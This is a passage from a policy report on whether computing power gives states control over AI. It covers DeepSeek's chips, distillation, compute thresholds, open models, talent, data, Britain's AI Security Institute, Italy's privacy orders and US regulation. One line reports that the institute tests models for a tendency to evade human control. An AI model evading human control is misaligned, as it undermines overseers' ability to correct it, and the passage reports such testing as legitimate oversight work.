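The $5.6 million figure covers only the final training run. It leaves out earlier research and failed experiments, as DeepSeek says, and it uses the price of renting chips rather than the cost of building a cluster. Liang's hedge fund publicly admitted to owning 10,000 A100s, and the chip analyst Dylan Patel guessed that DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, which translates a 2024 interview with Liang. DeepSeek therefore showed that a strong team with many more chips for experiments can finish a near-frontier model with 2,048, not that anyone with 2,048 chips can build one.

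In that interview Liang said that money had never been the company's problem, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Liang did not present efficiency as a way around these export controls, and estimated that even the best Chinese developers needed four times as much compute as the world's best: twice as much because of weaker model design and training, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently.

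Two years later the shortage was still there. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reports on leaked minutes of a July 2026 meeting with investors. According to the minutes, DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and had about a twentieth of their compute. It had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series GPUs, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. Money was now a problem too, because the largest models had about 800 billion active parameters and DeepSeek couldn't afford to train one of that size even if it spent all its new funding on compute.

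DeepSeek has not confirmed the minutes, and a founder who is raising money has a reason to blame a lack of resources. But the leak was probably not pure invention, because days after the comments spread, the company told investors that it was suspending its next funding round, according to Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. The figures also fit the earlier calculation, in which a developer that always has a twentieth of the leader's compute should be about 13 months behind if g = 3. But g is so uncertain that one match is weak evidence.

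DeepSeek has used more compute to train its later models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's report on its next major model, describes a version with 49 billion active parameters, trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, training took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three times as much as V3. The company put V4 three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. When working with a million tokens of text, V4 needs 27% as much computation for each new token as the previous model did. DeepSeek has used such savings to offer bigger models and support longer tasks, and it still wants more chips.

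It is not clear which chips trained V4. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (November 2026) found that the published parameters of some Chinese models, including Kimi K3 and the smaller version of V4, contain numerical patterns that match Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow China to buy. The patterns come from how the developers created the models' initial values, so they support but don't prove the idea that Blackwell chips also did the training. If Blackwell chips did, some of the best evidence for catching up through software is partly evidence of smuggling or of renting chips abroad.

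DeepSeek is also moving towards Chinese hardware. According to Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, Chinese chips worked well for inference in June 2026 but struggled with training. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports from the leaked minutes that Huawei had allocated 16,000 Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek. DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on that chip in 2027 (Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). For now, DeepSeek "has models but cannot buy the compute it needs" (Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*).

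### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer gives a teacher model many problems and keeps the good answers, ideally with the reasoning that led to them. The developer then trains a student model to produce the same output. This takes much less compute than training the student by trial and error, because the developer already has good answers to train it on.

A developer that owns the teacher model can train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, as well as on the teacher's text. DeepSeek distilled V3's reasoning skills from R1, another of its own models. For V4, it first trained separate expert models in subjects such as mathematics and coding. It then had a single student model write its own answers and used the experts' probabilities to correct it.

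A developer can also distil a competitor's model by paying for access and saving the answers. The developer sees only the text, and perhaps not the reasoning, but still benefits from compute that someone else bought. A country with few chips can therefore get some of the results of American compute without importing any hardware. Distillation could partly explain why models such as Kimi K2.5 caught up surprisingly fast, though the speed alone doesn't show that anyone copied. For this reason, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves distilled models out of its main estimate of g.

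Distillation helps countries with little compute narrow the gap with the leader, but it doesn't put them at the frontier. Someone must first train the stronger model, and a model trained on its answers can rarely gain abilities from them that the stronger model lacks. The leader's home state can also try to block distillation by limiting foreigners' access to the best models. The United States limited such access in June 2026, though for other reasons.

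### Why fixed compute thresholds age

Any fixed compute threshold, such as the EU's, goes out of date. A threshold meant to cover a particular dangerous ability has to fall as efficiency improves, by a factor of three a year if g = 3. One meant to cover only the frontier has to rise about fivefold a year, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes.

There is already evidence of both problems. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 will exceed 10^26. GPT-4, released in 2023, used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts it above the EU's threshold, and it scores 126 on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scores 146 but used a fifth of that compute, which puts it below the threshold. By the rough calculation above, even V4's pretraining falls just short of it.

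The researcher Sara Hooker, whom Ansari quotes, considers hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter for picking out models to examine more closely. The two positions are partly compatible. If a low-risk model crosses the threshold, its developer has to run some extra tests, and a regulator can correct for that. A dangerous model below the threshold is a bigger problem, because the filter alone won't find it. The European Commission can designate smaller models, but this power helps only if someone tells it which ones to examine.

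Compute spent at inference is harder to deal with. A developer can let a finished model reason for longer, or have it write a hundred answers and pick the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a model that does much more computation per answer may need only 10^24 FLOP of training to gain an ability that would take 10^26 in a model that answers at once. Every threshold it reviewed counts training compute, and none imposes duties based on inference compute. It also lists other ways that Pistillo and Villalobos identified to stay below a threshold, such as reusing parts of existing models.

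*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that a model as weak as GPT-4 probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times more inference compute, because performance levels off as compute is added. But developers are quickly finding ways to use more compute before performance levels off.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* considers making cloud companies track when a model's inference compute passes a threshold. The companies would have to know which model each customer is running. A chatbot with millions of ordinary users might also pass the threshold long before a single group using a lot of compute on one dangerous problem. And a company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has no cloud provider to report it. A host state could extend its rules to such companies, but it would have to inspect sites that are much smaller and far more numerous than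 those used to train frontier models.

### Open models as a fallback

The US government could have Fable 5 switched off, but no government can switch off an open-weight model that another country has already downloaded. According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek has released its models since R1 under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. Neither the company nor the Chinese government can recall the copies.

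A small country can also adapt an open model with far less compute than it takes to train one. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, gives figures for two national projects. Apertus, a Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, took about 6 million GPU hours to train from scratch. The Singaporean SEA-LION project used about 76,000 GPU hours, roughly an eightieth as many, to adapt a Llama model of the same size to South-East Asian languages.

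Running a model for a whole country takes more hardware than storing it. A single copy of the largest V4 model takes up at least 800 gigabytes, the memory of ten H100s, and can serve only a limited number of people at once. The amount of hardware needed depends on what people use the model for, as a rough estimate for a country of 10 million shows. The estimate uses a speed of 1,589 tokens a second per chip, which the Chinese developer MiniMax reports for its M4 model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT, about the same as competing models reach on Nvidia's GB300 (Downing (2026), in *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). The other assumptions are that peak demand is three times the average, that reading users' text takes as many chips as writing the answers, and that each chip draws two kilowatts including servers and cooling.

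| | Chatbots | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 5 million | 1 million |
| Tokens written per user per day | 20,000 | 5 million |
| Tokens written per day | 100 billion | 5 trillion |
| Chips needed | about 4,400 | about 220,000 |
| Power | about 9 megawatts | about 440 megawatts |

The numbers of users and tokens are guesses, and MiniMax's speed may be hard to match in ordinary use. If real chips ran at half that speed, both totals would double. But the difference between the columns is so large that the conclusion would still hold. Many middle-income countries could afford a national chatbot as a fallback. A country with a million workers relying on AI agents would need more than half as much power as all of Norway's large data centres had in June 2026. Agents can do much of their work at night, and spreading it evenly over the day would cut the need to about 73,000 chips, still far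 more than most countries have.

Some of the work could move to people's own computers. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer GPU matched the best models from a year earlier or less. Such models could help individuals through a cut-off, though a hospital or a tax office would probably want something more reliable than its employees' personal computers.

A country with enough chips would still depend on others for its next model. Most of the best open models come from a few Chinese companies, which could stop publishing them for commercial reasons or on orders from Beijing. The model the country already had would keep working but fall further behind each month.

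Governments also can't recall an open model from people who misuse it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 could turn public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. To protect its networks from such attacks, a government may need newer models than the attackers have and the compute to run them.

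## Whether talent or data matters more

DeepSeek matched a Meta model trained with far more computing power on better chips, so researchers' skill must matter a good deal. One objection to the 2024 claim is that a country should worry more about researchers than hardware. Another is that data is the scarce input, since every developer has already trained on much the same public internet. Either objection could be right about building AI and still matter little for governing it, because governance depends on whether a state can find, measure and withhold an input.

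### What skilled people add

A skilled team can make up for a shortage of chips, but no team can train a model without any. Meta was short of talent rather than chips in 2025. It owned hundreds of thousands of AI chips, but its Llama 4 models disappointed many users, and that summer it offered researchers at rival companies pay packages reportedly worth $100 million or more. Meta probably wouldn't have made those offers if more chips could have fixed the problem.

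Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed more than 400 AI researchers for a 2023 study. Most did not see compute as their main constraint, and more would spend extra money on hiring than on compute. But the survey covered the whole field, and probably few respondents were training frontier models.

Studies of where leading AI researchers come from usually look at who publishes at NeurIPS, one of the top AI conferences. In 2019, 29% of these researchers had started out at Chinese universities. By 2025 about half had, while the American share had fallen from 20% to 12%. *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, published by City AM, reports that nine of the ten universities that had educated the most NeurIPS authors as undergraduates were in China. The conference accepted more than three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, so the later figures include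 more researchers below the very top of the field.

MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that the United States was still the top destination for leading researchers and had 60% of the top AI institutions. The country also depended heavily on China, because Americans and people with first degrees from China together made up 75% of the leading researchers at those institutions.

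### DeepSeek's authors

The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, has twice traced the careers of the people named on DeepSeek's main papers.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors who had only ever worked or studied in China, where known | 55.2% | 53.5% |
| Median citations, all authors | 249 | 681 |
| Median citations, the 31 people on every paper | about 700 | about 1,200 |

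The Hoover team could not establish a career history for 85 of the 356 authors, so the share who never left China could be anywhere from 41% to 65%. It is probably in the upper half of that range, since people with no record are likely to be young. Ten of the 31 people named on every paper had spent their whole careers in China. The 80 authors who had worked or studied in the United States were the most cited group, with an average of 4,108 citations.

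Of the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. The Hoover Institution takes this as evidence that the United States trains researchers who then leave, but its sample can't show that because everyone in it wrote papers for a Chinese company. Most of them would live in China even if nearly all other Chinese researchers in America had stayed.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) avoided this problem by taking 675 researchers who had papers at NeurIPS in 2019 and looking up where they later worked. Of the 100 who came from China and worked in the United States in 2019, 87 still worked there. The United States therefore seems to keep most of the leading Chinese researchers it attracts, but more leading Chinese researchers now never move there.

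Hoover's other conclusion, that a company can get close to the frontier with a staff most of whom never trained or worked in America, is much stronger. It means American visa policy could not have stopped DeepSeek. In the 2025 version of the study, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Johnston and Zegart complain that US policy concentrates on compute and export controls and neglects the competition for people. That is a fair criticism of a policy meant to keep the US ahead, but it doesn't show that export controls fail, because DeepSeek's researchers say that chips are what they lack.

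### Whether talent brings compute

Good researchers can get compute quickly. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by a former chief scientist of OpenAI, raised $1 billion in September 2024, when it had about ten employees and no product, and planned to spend much of the money on computing power. Huawei reportedly set aside 16,000 chips for DeepSeek only after DeepSeek had become famous.

Compute also attracts researchers. Liang said in the 2024 interview that anyone at DeepSeek with an idea could use its training cluster without asking for approval, which is an unusual offer for a young engineer. In KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, says that researchers once had to move to the United States to do the best AI research, but that by 2025 they had plenty of chances to work at the forefront in China.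 Compute can't have been the only reason Yao Shunyu left OpenAI to become chief AI scientist at Tencent, which can't freely buy the best American chips.

For a company in a country that can import chips, talent probably comes first, because investors will pay for the hardware. Which comes first matters less if the country can't import chips, as DeepSeek's case shows. Small countries have a different problem, which is keeping talent. A good team in Nairobi can rent machines abroad, but its members can also move to California, and a local cluster gives them one reason to stay.

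AI may weaken the case for talent. Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister in a letter that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models" and that this seems to speed up development (reproduced in part in Byrne 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). If AI takes over much of the research, a country with enough compute could run thousands of artificial researchers and would depend less on where human researchers live. The institute considers it highly uncertain how far this will go, but any such shift would strengthen the case for compute.

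### Whether a state can withhold its researchers

Researchers are fairly easy to find if they publish. The Hoover team identified 356 from author lists, though DeepSeek could prevent this by leaving names off its papers. Measuring their talent is much harder. The median DeepSeek author's citations almost tripled in a year, but that doesn't mean the engineers became nearly three times as skilled. The number rose partly because the field took up the company's 2025 papers so quickly and partly because the group being measured had changed.

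Governments have some control over where skilled people go and what work they do. The United States can refuse a visa, and it already limits what Americans may do for Chinese chip factories. In 2025, some DeepSeek employees reportedly had to hand in their passports. Such measures can keep a researcher in or out of a country because a researcher, like a chip, can be in only one place at a time. But they don't contain what the researcher knows, which may already be published or known to former colleagues.

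The supply of AI researchers is hard to use as a chokepoint because China educates a large share of them and the United States employs many of the best. If the United States sent its Chinese researchers home, it would damage its own companies first and strengthen their competitors. China could keep all its graduates at home, but it would then have to find them frontier work with about a tenth of the world's AI compute.

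The need for talent is a strong objection to the idea that a country can build frontier AI just by acquiring chips, but a state can withhold compute much more effectively than talent.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Expertise may be more useful for examining other countries' AI than for controlling who builds it. The best example is Britain's AI Security Institute, set up in November 2023 and part of the government's science department. It tests the most advanced models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or a tendency to evade human control. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for it.

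The computers are small by frontier standards. One of them, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 H100-generation Nvidia chips, or about 0.03% of the world total that Stanford reported. Yet by July 2026, the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major frontier developers, according to its parent department's annual report (DSIT, 2026).

The testing has changed products. In a written answer to Parliament in March 2026, headed *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed many weaknesses that the institute found before they released their models. A minister has reason to praise the government's own institute, but OpenAI had described similar fixes in September 2025. Since the companies sell the same models everywhere, users in other countries benefit too. Britain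 has therefore gained influence over AI development abroad, one of the four kinds of power, without hosting the training.

The institute has also influenced other governments. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. Several of these bodies, including the American one, use Inspect, the institute's free software for testing models. An agency that writes the tests has some say over what counts as a dangerous result, though anyone can change Inspect or use something else.

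### Seventeen days without access

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had examined them. An official said the request was made "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

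The White House dropped the request after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) describes the change as part of a softer American attitude to international safety work. Narayan had lobbied for the change. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the minister, asked whether the arrangement would last, answered, "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed".

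The episode helps to separate the roles of expertise, computing power and access to models in the institute's influence. During those 17 days the institute had the same staff and computers as before, but Washington could still ask developers to withhold their new models. Neither expertise nor British compute was enough to guarantee access. The institute has no legal power to demand it, so it needs the developer's consent, and the developer's home government can ask the developer to withdraw that consent.

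Expertise explains why developers agreed. People with backgrounds in intelligence and at rival laboratories examine their models skillfully, and the developers can tell customers about it. A government without that expertise would have less to offer them. Expertise may also explain why Washington gave way, although the published accounts credit lobbying and a summit that King Charles hosted.

Compute plays a supporting role that may be growing. In July 2026 the institute warned that low-budget tests can understate what a model can do in cyberattacks, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). An agent that fails with a small computing budget may succeed with a larger one, so a tester who lacks the computing power for the larger run may pass a dangerous model. When the institute tests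 a closed model, it also depends on the developer, because much of the computing normally happens on the developer's own machines. It can test open-weight models without anyone's permission if it has the hardware, so the public computers give it real independence with those models.

The European Commission has the legal powers that Britain lacks, but only about a third as many people to evaluate models. Parliament could give the institute a legal right to test any frontier model before it is sold in Britain. The institute's strength would then come from the British market, which is much smaller than the EU's, and a developer might still have to refuse the test if the American government ordered it to.

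Britain has since tried to use the institute's reputation to gain influence in international negotiations. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, made its letter public and warned that control over AI might be slipping. The government offered the institute's expertise to other countries and promised to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 summit, in Miami, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain takes over the G20 presidency afterwards, which would give it a say in the agenda even without the institute. No government has yet signed up to the standards, so it is too early to say how much influence the expertise has given Britain.

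The institute is a counterexample to the strongest version of the compute claim, that whoever has the most hardware makes the rules. A country with a tiny share of the world's AI compute has repeatedly got American companies to fix their models. But the September request fits the more modest version fairly well, because a state that depends on others for its technology may lose access at short notice.

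### Whether developers are running out of data

Data lacks most of the properties that make compute practical to regulate, mainly because it is easy to copy. Many people can also supply text. Regulators can count tokens, but the count doesn't measure quality, and a trillion tokens of spam are less useful than a few million of good mathematics.

Data could still be the scarcest ingredient for building AI. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the usable stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens, after allowing for poor quality and for training on the same text more than once. They expected developers to use it all between 2026 and 2032. DeepSeek more than doubled its training data in the 16 months between V3 and V4, to 33 trillion tokens. If its data kept growing at that rate, it would reach 300 trillion tokens around the end of 2029.

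Website owners have also begun to object to AI developers using their data. Longpre and colleagues, in *Consent in Crisis* (2024), examined a widely used collection of web pages and found that within about a year the most important and best-maintained sites had put over a quarter of their text off limits to AI developers. The sites mostly used a file to ask automated visitors to stay away, but developers can ignore that request or use copies of the text they already have. Large platforms protect their data better by blocking access and charging for it. Reddit, for example, reportedly licensed its users' posts to Google for $60 million a year.

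Developers can partly replace human data with synthetic data, which models generate. Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose the rarer patterns in the original data and eventually produce nonsense. Later work found that this mostly doesn't happen if developers keep the human data in the training set. Synthetic data works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding.

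Models can write training data, but this takes compute. Writing a token takes about a third as many operations as training on one, so if a developer keeps everything the model writes, making the data adds a third to the compute needed to train on it once. If only one answer in ten is good enough to keep, making the data takes more than three times as much compute as the training. A shortage of human text therefore makes hardware more valuable, and the countries with the most chips would be best able to replace the missing data.

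### Data that only one state or community has

Unpublished data is a better candidate for a national advantage. A health service can keep its patients' records on its own machines and let researchers use them only there, and a Chinese police force can do the same with its camera footage. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, studied Chinese facial-recognition companies that won police contracts. Those whose contracts gave them access to more surveillance data went on to develop more software, including products for commercial customers. State-held data can therefore help an industry, but facial recognition is a narrow field, and a large collection of faces would do little to improve a model that writes programs.

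Small language communities have tried both sharing their language data and withholding it. In 2023 Iceland's government worked with OpenAI, and Icelandic volunteers corrected GPT-4's answers in their language. Iceland wanted the model to produce good Icelandic but had no obvious way to demand anything more, since OpenAI could sell the model almost everywhere without Iceland's help.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, refused to give foreign technology companies the hundreds of hours of Māori speech it had collected, and used the recordings to build its own speech recognition. Its refusal did not keep the language out of Whisper, a speech model that OpenAI released in 2022. OpenAI trained Whisper on audio from the internet, including 1,381 hours that it had labelled as Māori. Whisper made many errors in Māori, so Te Hiku's recordings kept some of their value.

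A government might also restrict data because it is dangerous. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported on biological models whose developers leave risky material out of the training data. The method worked and did little harm to the models' other abilities, but fine-tuning the finished model on the missing data might undo it. The safeguard would be stronger if that data were hard to get, but much of it is already in public databases.

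In building AI, special data gives a country an advantage in particular products but little leverage over a frontier developer that has the rest of the world's text. Training a model on that data also still requires hardware.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Data gives a state much more power when the state uses it as a legal reason to act. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI, which had no office in the EU, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a fault in ChatGPT had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations. Italy hosted Leonardo, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, but the machine had nothing to do with the case.

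OpenAI cut off its Italian users within about a day. It let them back in on 28 April, after explaining more clearly how it used personal data, asking Italian users to confirm their age and giving Europeans a form to object to the use of their data in training. The form was available outside Italy, so the Garante's order also changed the product for people in other countries. Two weeks after the order, European data protection authorities set up a joint task force on ChatGPT.

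The legal case went much worse for the Garante. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine after finding that OpenAI had no adequate legal basis for training ChatGPT on personal data. This was the first fine for generative AI under EU privacy law, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that a court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

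According to PPC Land, a trade publication, the court held that Italy had no right to judge OpenAI, not that the company had obeyed the law. EU privacy law gives the lead to the regulator in the country where a company has its main European establishment, and OpenAI had put its own in Ireland by the time the Garante imposed the fine. A company can therefore influence which European regulator it faces by choosing where to open an office.

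The annulment came almost three years after OpenAI changed ChatGPT. As with the American order of June 2026, the developer complied within hours or days, and doubts about the regulator's authority mattered only later. An emergency order can work even if its legal basis is weak, as long as the company wants to keep doing business in the country.

Personal data gave Italy's Garante its legal authority, but OpenAI responded because it wanted customers in Italy, and probably because two dozen other European regulators could have copied the order. The case shows that a state can regulate AI at home without compute. It doesn't show that data can replace compute as a point of control, since the same law would have achieved very little if Italy had had no customers to offer.

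The Garante also never made OpenAI remove what its models had learned from Italians' data, and separating one person's data from billions of parameters is very difficult. The remedy in an American case was similarly limited. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. It promised to destroy the files but kept its models.

### Italy's order against DeepSeek

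DeepSeek had much less reason to cooperate. The Garante sent it questions on 28 January 2025. Reuters' *Italy's privacy watchdog blocks Chinese AI app DeepSeek* (2025) reports that the app was no longer in Italian app stores by the next day. DeepSeek answered that it had not entered the Italian market, had no plans to do so and was not subject to EU privacy law.

The Garante rejected this in its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) and ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that DeepSeek stored users' data in China, published its privacy policy only in English and had appointed no representative in the EU. The order also records that the website still worked.

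DeepSeek was still working in Italy ten months later. On 10 December 2025, officials at Italy's consumer authority typed "how are you?" into it and got a friendly answer in Italian. They were conducting a separate investigation into whether DeepSeek properly warned users that its answers could be wrong. DeepSeek had told the Garante that it wasn't in the Italian market, but it explained itself to the consumer authority at a hearing and promised permanent warnings in Italian, Italian terms of use and work on reducing errors. According to the authority's decision, AGCM (2025), the Italian terms would be the site's first country-specific version.

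The two cases show what a regulator can do to a company with no offices, staff or paying customers within reach. An order to leave removed the app, which depended on Apple and Google, but not the website. A request for cheap changes succeeded. The Garante could have sought a block by Italian internet providers, but users can get round such blocks, and anyone with enough hardware can run DeepSeek's open-weight models in Italy without sending any data to China. Running the models this way largely removes both the privacy problem and the regulator's hold on DeepSeek.

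### Laws that keep data at home

Some governments go further than the Garante and require companies to store or process certain data within the country. The OECD counted about 100 such data localisation measures in around 40 countries by early 2023. Since 2015, Russia has required companies to keep Russians' personal data in Russia, and it blocked LinkedIn in 2016 for not doing so. India requires payment companies to store their Indian transaction data in India.

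Data localisation laws keep data in a building that the state's police and courts can search. If an American company runs the building, American authorities may also be able to obtain the data under the CLOUD Act. Localisation also doesn't restrict text already on the public internet, which makes up much of what developers train on, and a copy sent abroad illegally looks the same as any other file.

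A country with a strict data law also needs hardware. If hospital records may not leave the country, a hospital can use AI on them only if the model runs there too. A country with accelerators can require foreign developers to run their models locally, on machines they rent there or bring in. That puts the computing under the state's territorial jurisdiction, as Lehdonvirta and colleagues would hope, and gives cloud companies a reason to build there. A country without accelerators must either exempt AI services from the law or do without them, unless its hospitals can manage with models small enough for ordinary computers.

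## Whether governments can use the compute they have, alone or together

A country with accelerators can require its hospitals to keep their records within its borders and still let them use AI. But it has to pass that law and check that hospitals and cloud companies follow it. Any attempt to govern AI through compute also needs a government that wants the rule, legal authority to make it, technical staff who can spot a breach, and companies that comply.

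More hardware can't replace reporting rules, legal access to models or skilled staff. If the number of data centres in Norway doubled, the government would still not know which models customers train in them, because its regulation doesn't require that information. Britain has skilled testers, but no law entitles them to see a new model. EU law does provide for access, but the EU had only 36 people to evaluate models when enforcement began.

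Technical staff are especially scarce in poorer countries. *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai (Cai and Guan, 2026), argues that developing countries gain little from signing declarations on AI unless they can also evaluate models, regulate what their governments buy, build data sets and get access to compute. It treats compute as only one part of a country's capability, alongside research, capital, skilled people and institutions.

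### What the United States regulates

The United States has about 72% of the world's AI compute, most of the leading developers and plenty of experts. The main thing it lacks is the wish to regulate. On 19 November 2026 President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would "oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes the same remark as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", short for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. The difference matters because a president who rejects only "globalist" rules could still accept strict American ones. Trump also said AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

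Congress has still not passed a general law on frontier models, but it has addressed some specific harms. The Take It Down Act of 2025, for example, requires online platforms to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours. Laws on fraud and discrimination also apply to AI. But federal testing of frontier models before release is voluntary, as far as the public knows.

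States have gone further. California's law on frontier developers, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. It also set up a group to plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025 that gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. A state doesn't have to host the training to apply these laws. California can regulate OpenAI and Anthropic even when they train their models in Texas, because both companies have their headquarters in San Francisco.

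The federal government has tried to stop US states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws. That December, Trump used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, and he called for a federal law to override them. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the state laws stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

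The same government is very willing to withhold compute. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) points out that only days before the Shenzhen speech, the government had moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips. Withholding is also much easier than making rules. The Commerce Department can stop an export with a letter, but a law on how developers train or test models needs majorities in both chambers of Congress and usually the president's signature.

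Withholding AI can produce something like a rule. Anthropic, for example, promised the government early access to its models to get Fable 5 back on the market. But that promise binds only Anthropic, which negotiated it in private. The United States has more power to withhold AI than any other country, while the EU, with far less compute, has more binding rules for the companies that develop it. A future president or Congress could change this quickly, since the compute and the developers are already in the United States.

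### Forty-one local votes

Authority over American compute is also divided. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against data centres in nearly every one, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

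| Level of government | What it can decide |
|---|---|
| Town or county | Whether a company may build a data centre on a particular site |
| State | Retail electricity prices, state taxes, and rules for AI developers |
| Federal government | Chip exports, foreign access to models, and wholesale electricity rules |

A town can keep out a data centre that the president wants, but it can't require an audit of the models that a company trains there. Opponents talked about utility bills, water and air pollution, so the voters were using authority over land for its usual purposes rather than trying to govern AI.

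The votes probably won't affect American compute much soon. They mostly concern future building, and the country has more than 3,000 counties, so a company that loses in one can try another. But if refusals become common, companies will have fewer places with both land and power, and towns will be able to ask for more. The federal government may find it hard to overrule the towns. Even Trump's order against state AI laws proposed a federal law that would leave states their rules on data-centre infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.

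### Whether the companies hold the power

Companies own most of the compute that this report has so far treated as belonging to countries. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of the computing performance in their dataset of AI supercomputers rose from 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025.

Lehdonvirta argues in *Cloud Empires* (2022) that large internet companies have taken over work that states used to do. Pierre Omidyar, for example, founded eBay hoping that buyers and sellers would keep one another honest, but the company ended up writing rules, punishing fraud and settling cross-border disputes, which national courts handled badly. Its users can't vote on the rules, and a seller who leaves loses the customers and reputation built up there. Lehdonvirta suggests that users should organise to demand rights, as the merchants of medieval towns did.

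The book appeared before ChatGPT and isn't mainly about AI compute, but its argument applies there too. Cloud companies decide which countries get their best accelerators, and a developer decides who may use its best model. ORF Middle East noted that when Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations in April 2026, foreign banks and regulators could not compel the private American company to give them access. Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, concludes that private firms rather than states are writing the rules of the AI era.

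Governments have repeatedly made AI companies do things they didn't want to do. The US government did so in June 2026 and the Chinese government did so the same year, and neither needed to own the companies' computers. According to *Programmable Sovereignty*, China blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a developer of AI agents, and ordered the companies to undo the deal. Meta is American and Manus was legally a Singaporean company, but Manus had started in China, and the Chinese government objected to the transfer of Manus's technology and staff.

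Both sides are partly right, because the examples concern different kinds of decisions. Companies make nearly all the everyday decisions about price, access and safety testing, and governments step in occasionally. The successful interventions have mostly been prohibitions, such as orders to stop serving certain users, not to sell certain chips, or to undo a purchase. Making a company supply something is harder, as the foreign banks that wanted Mythos found.

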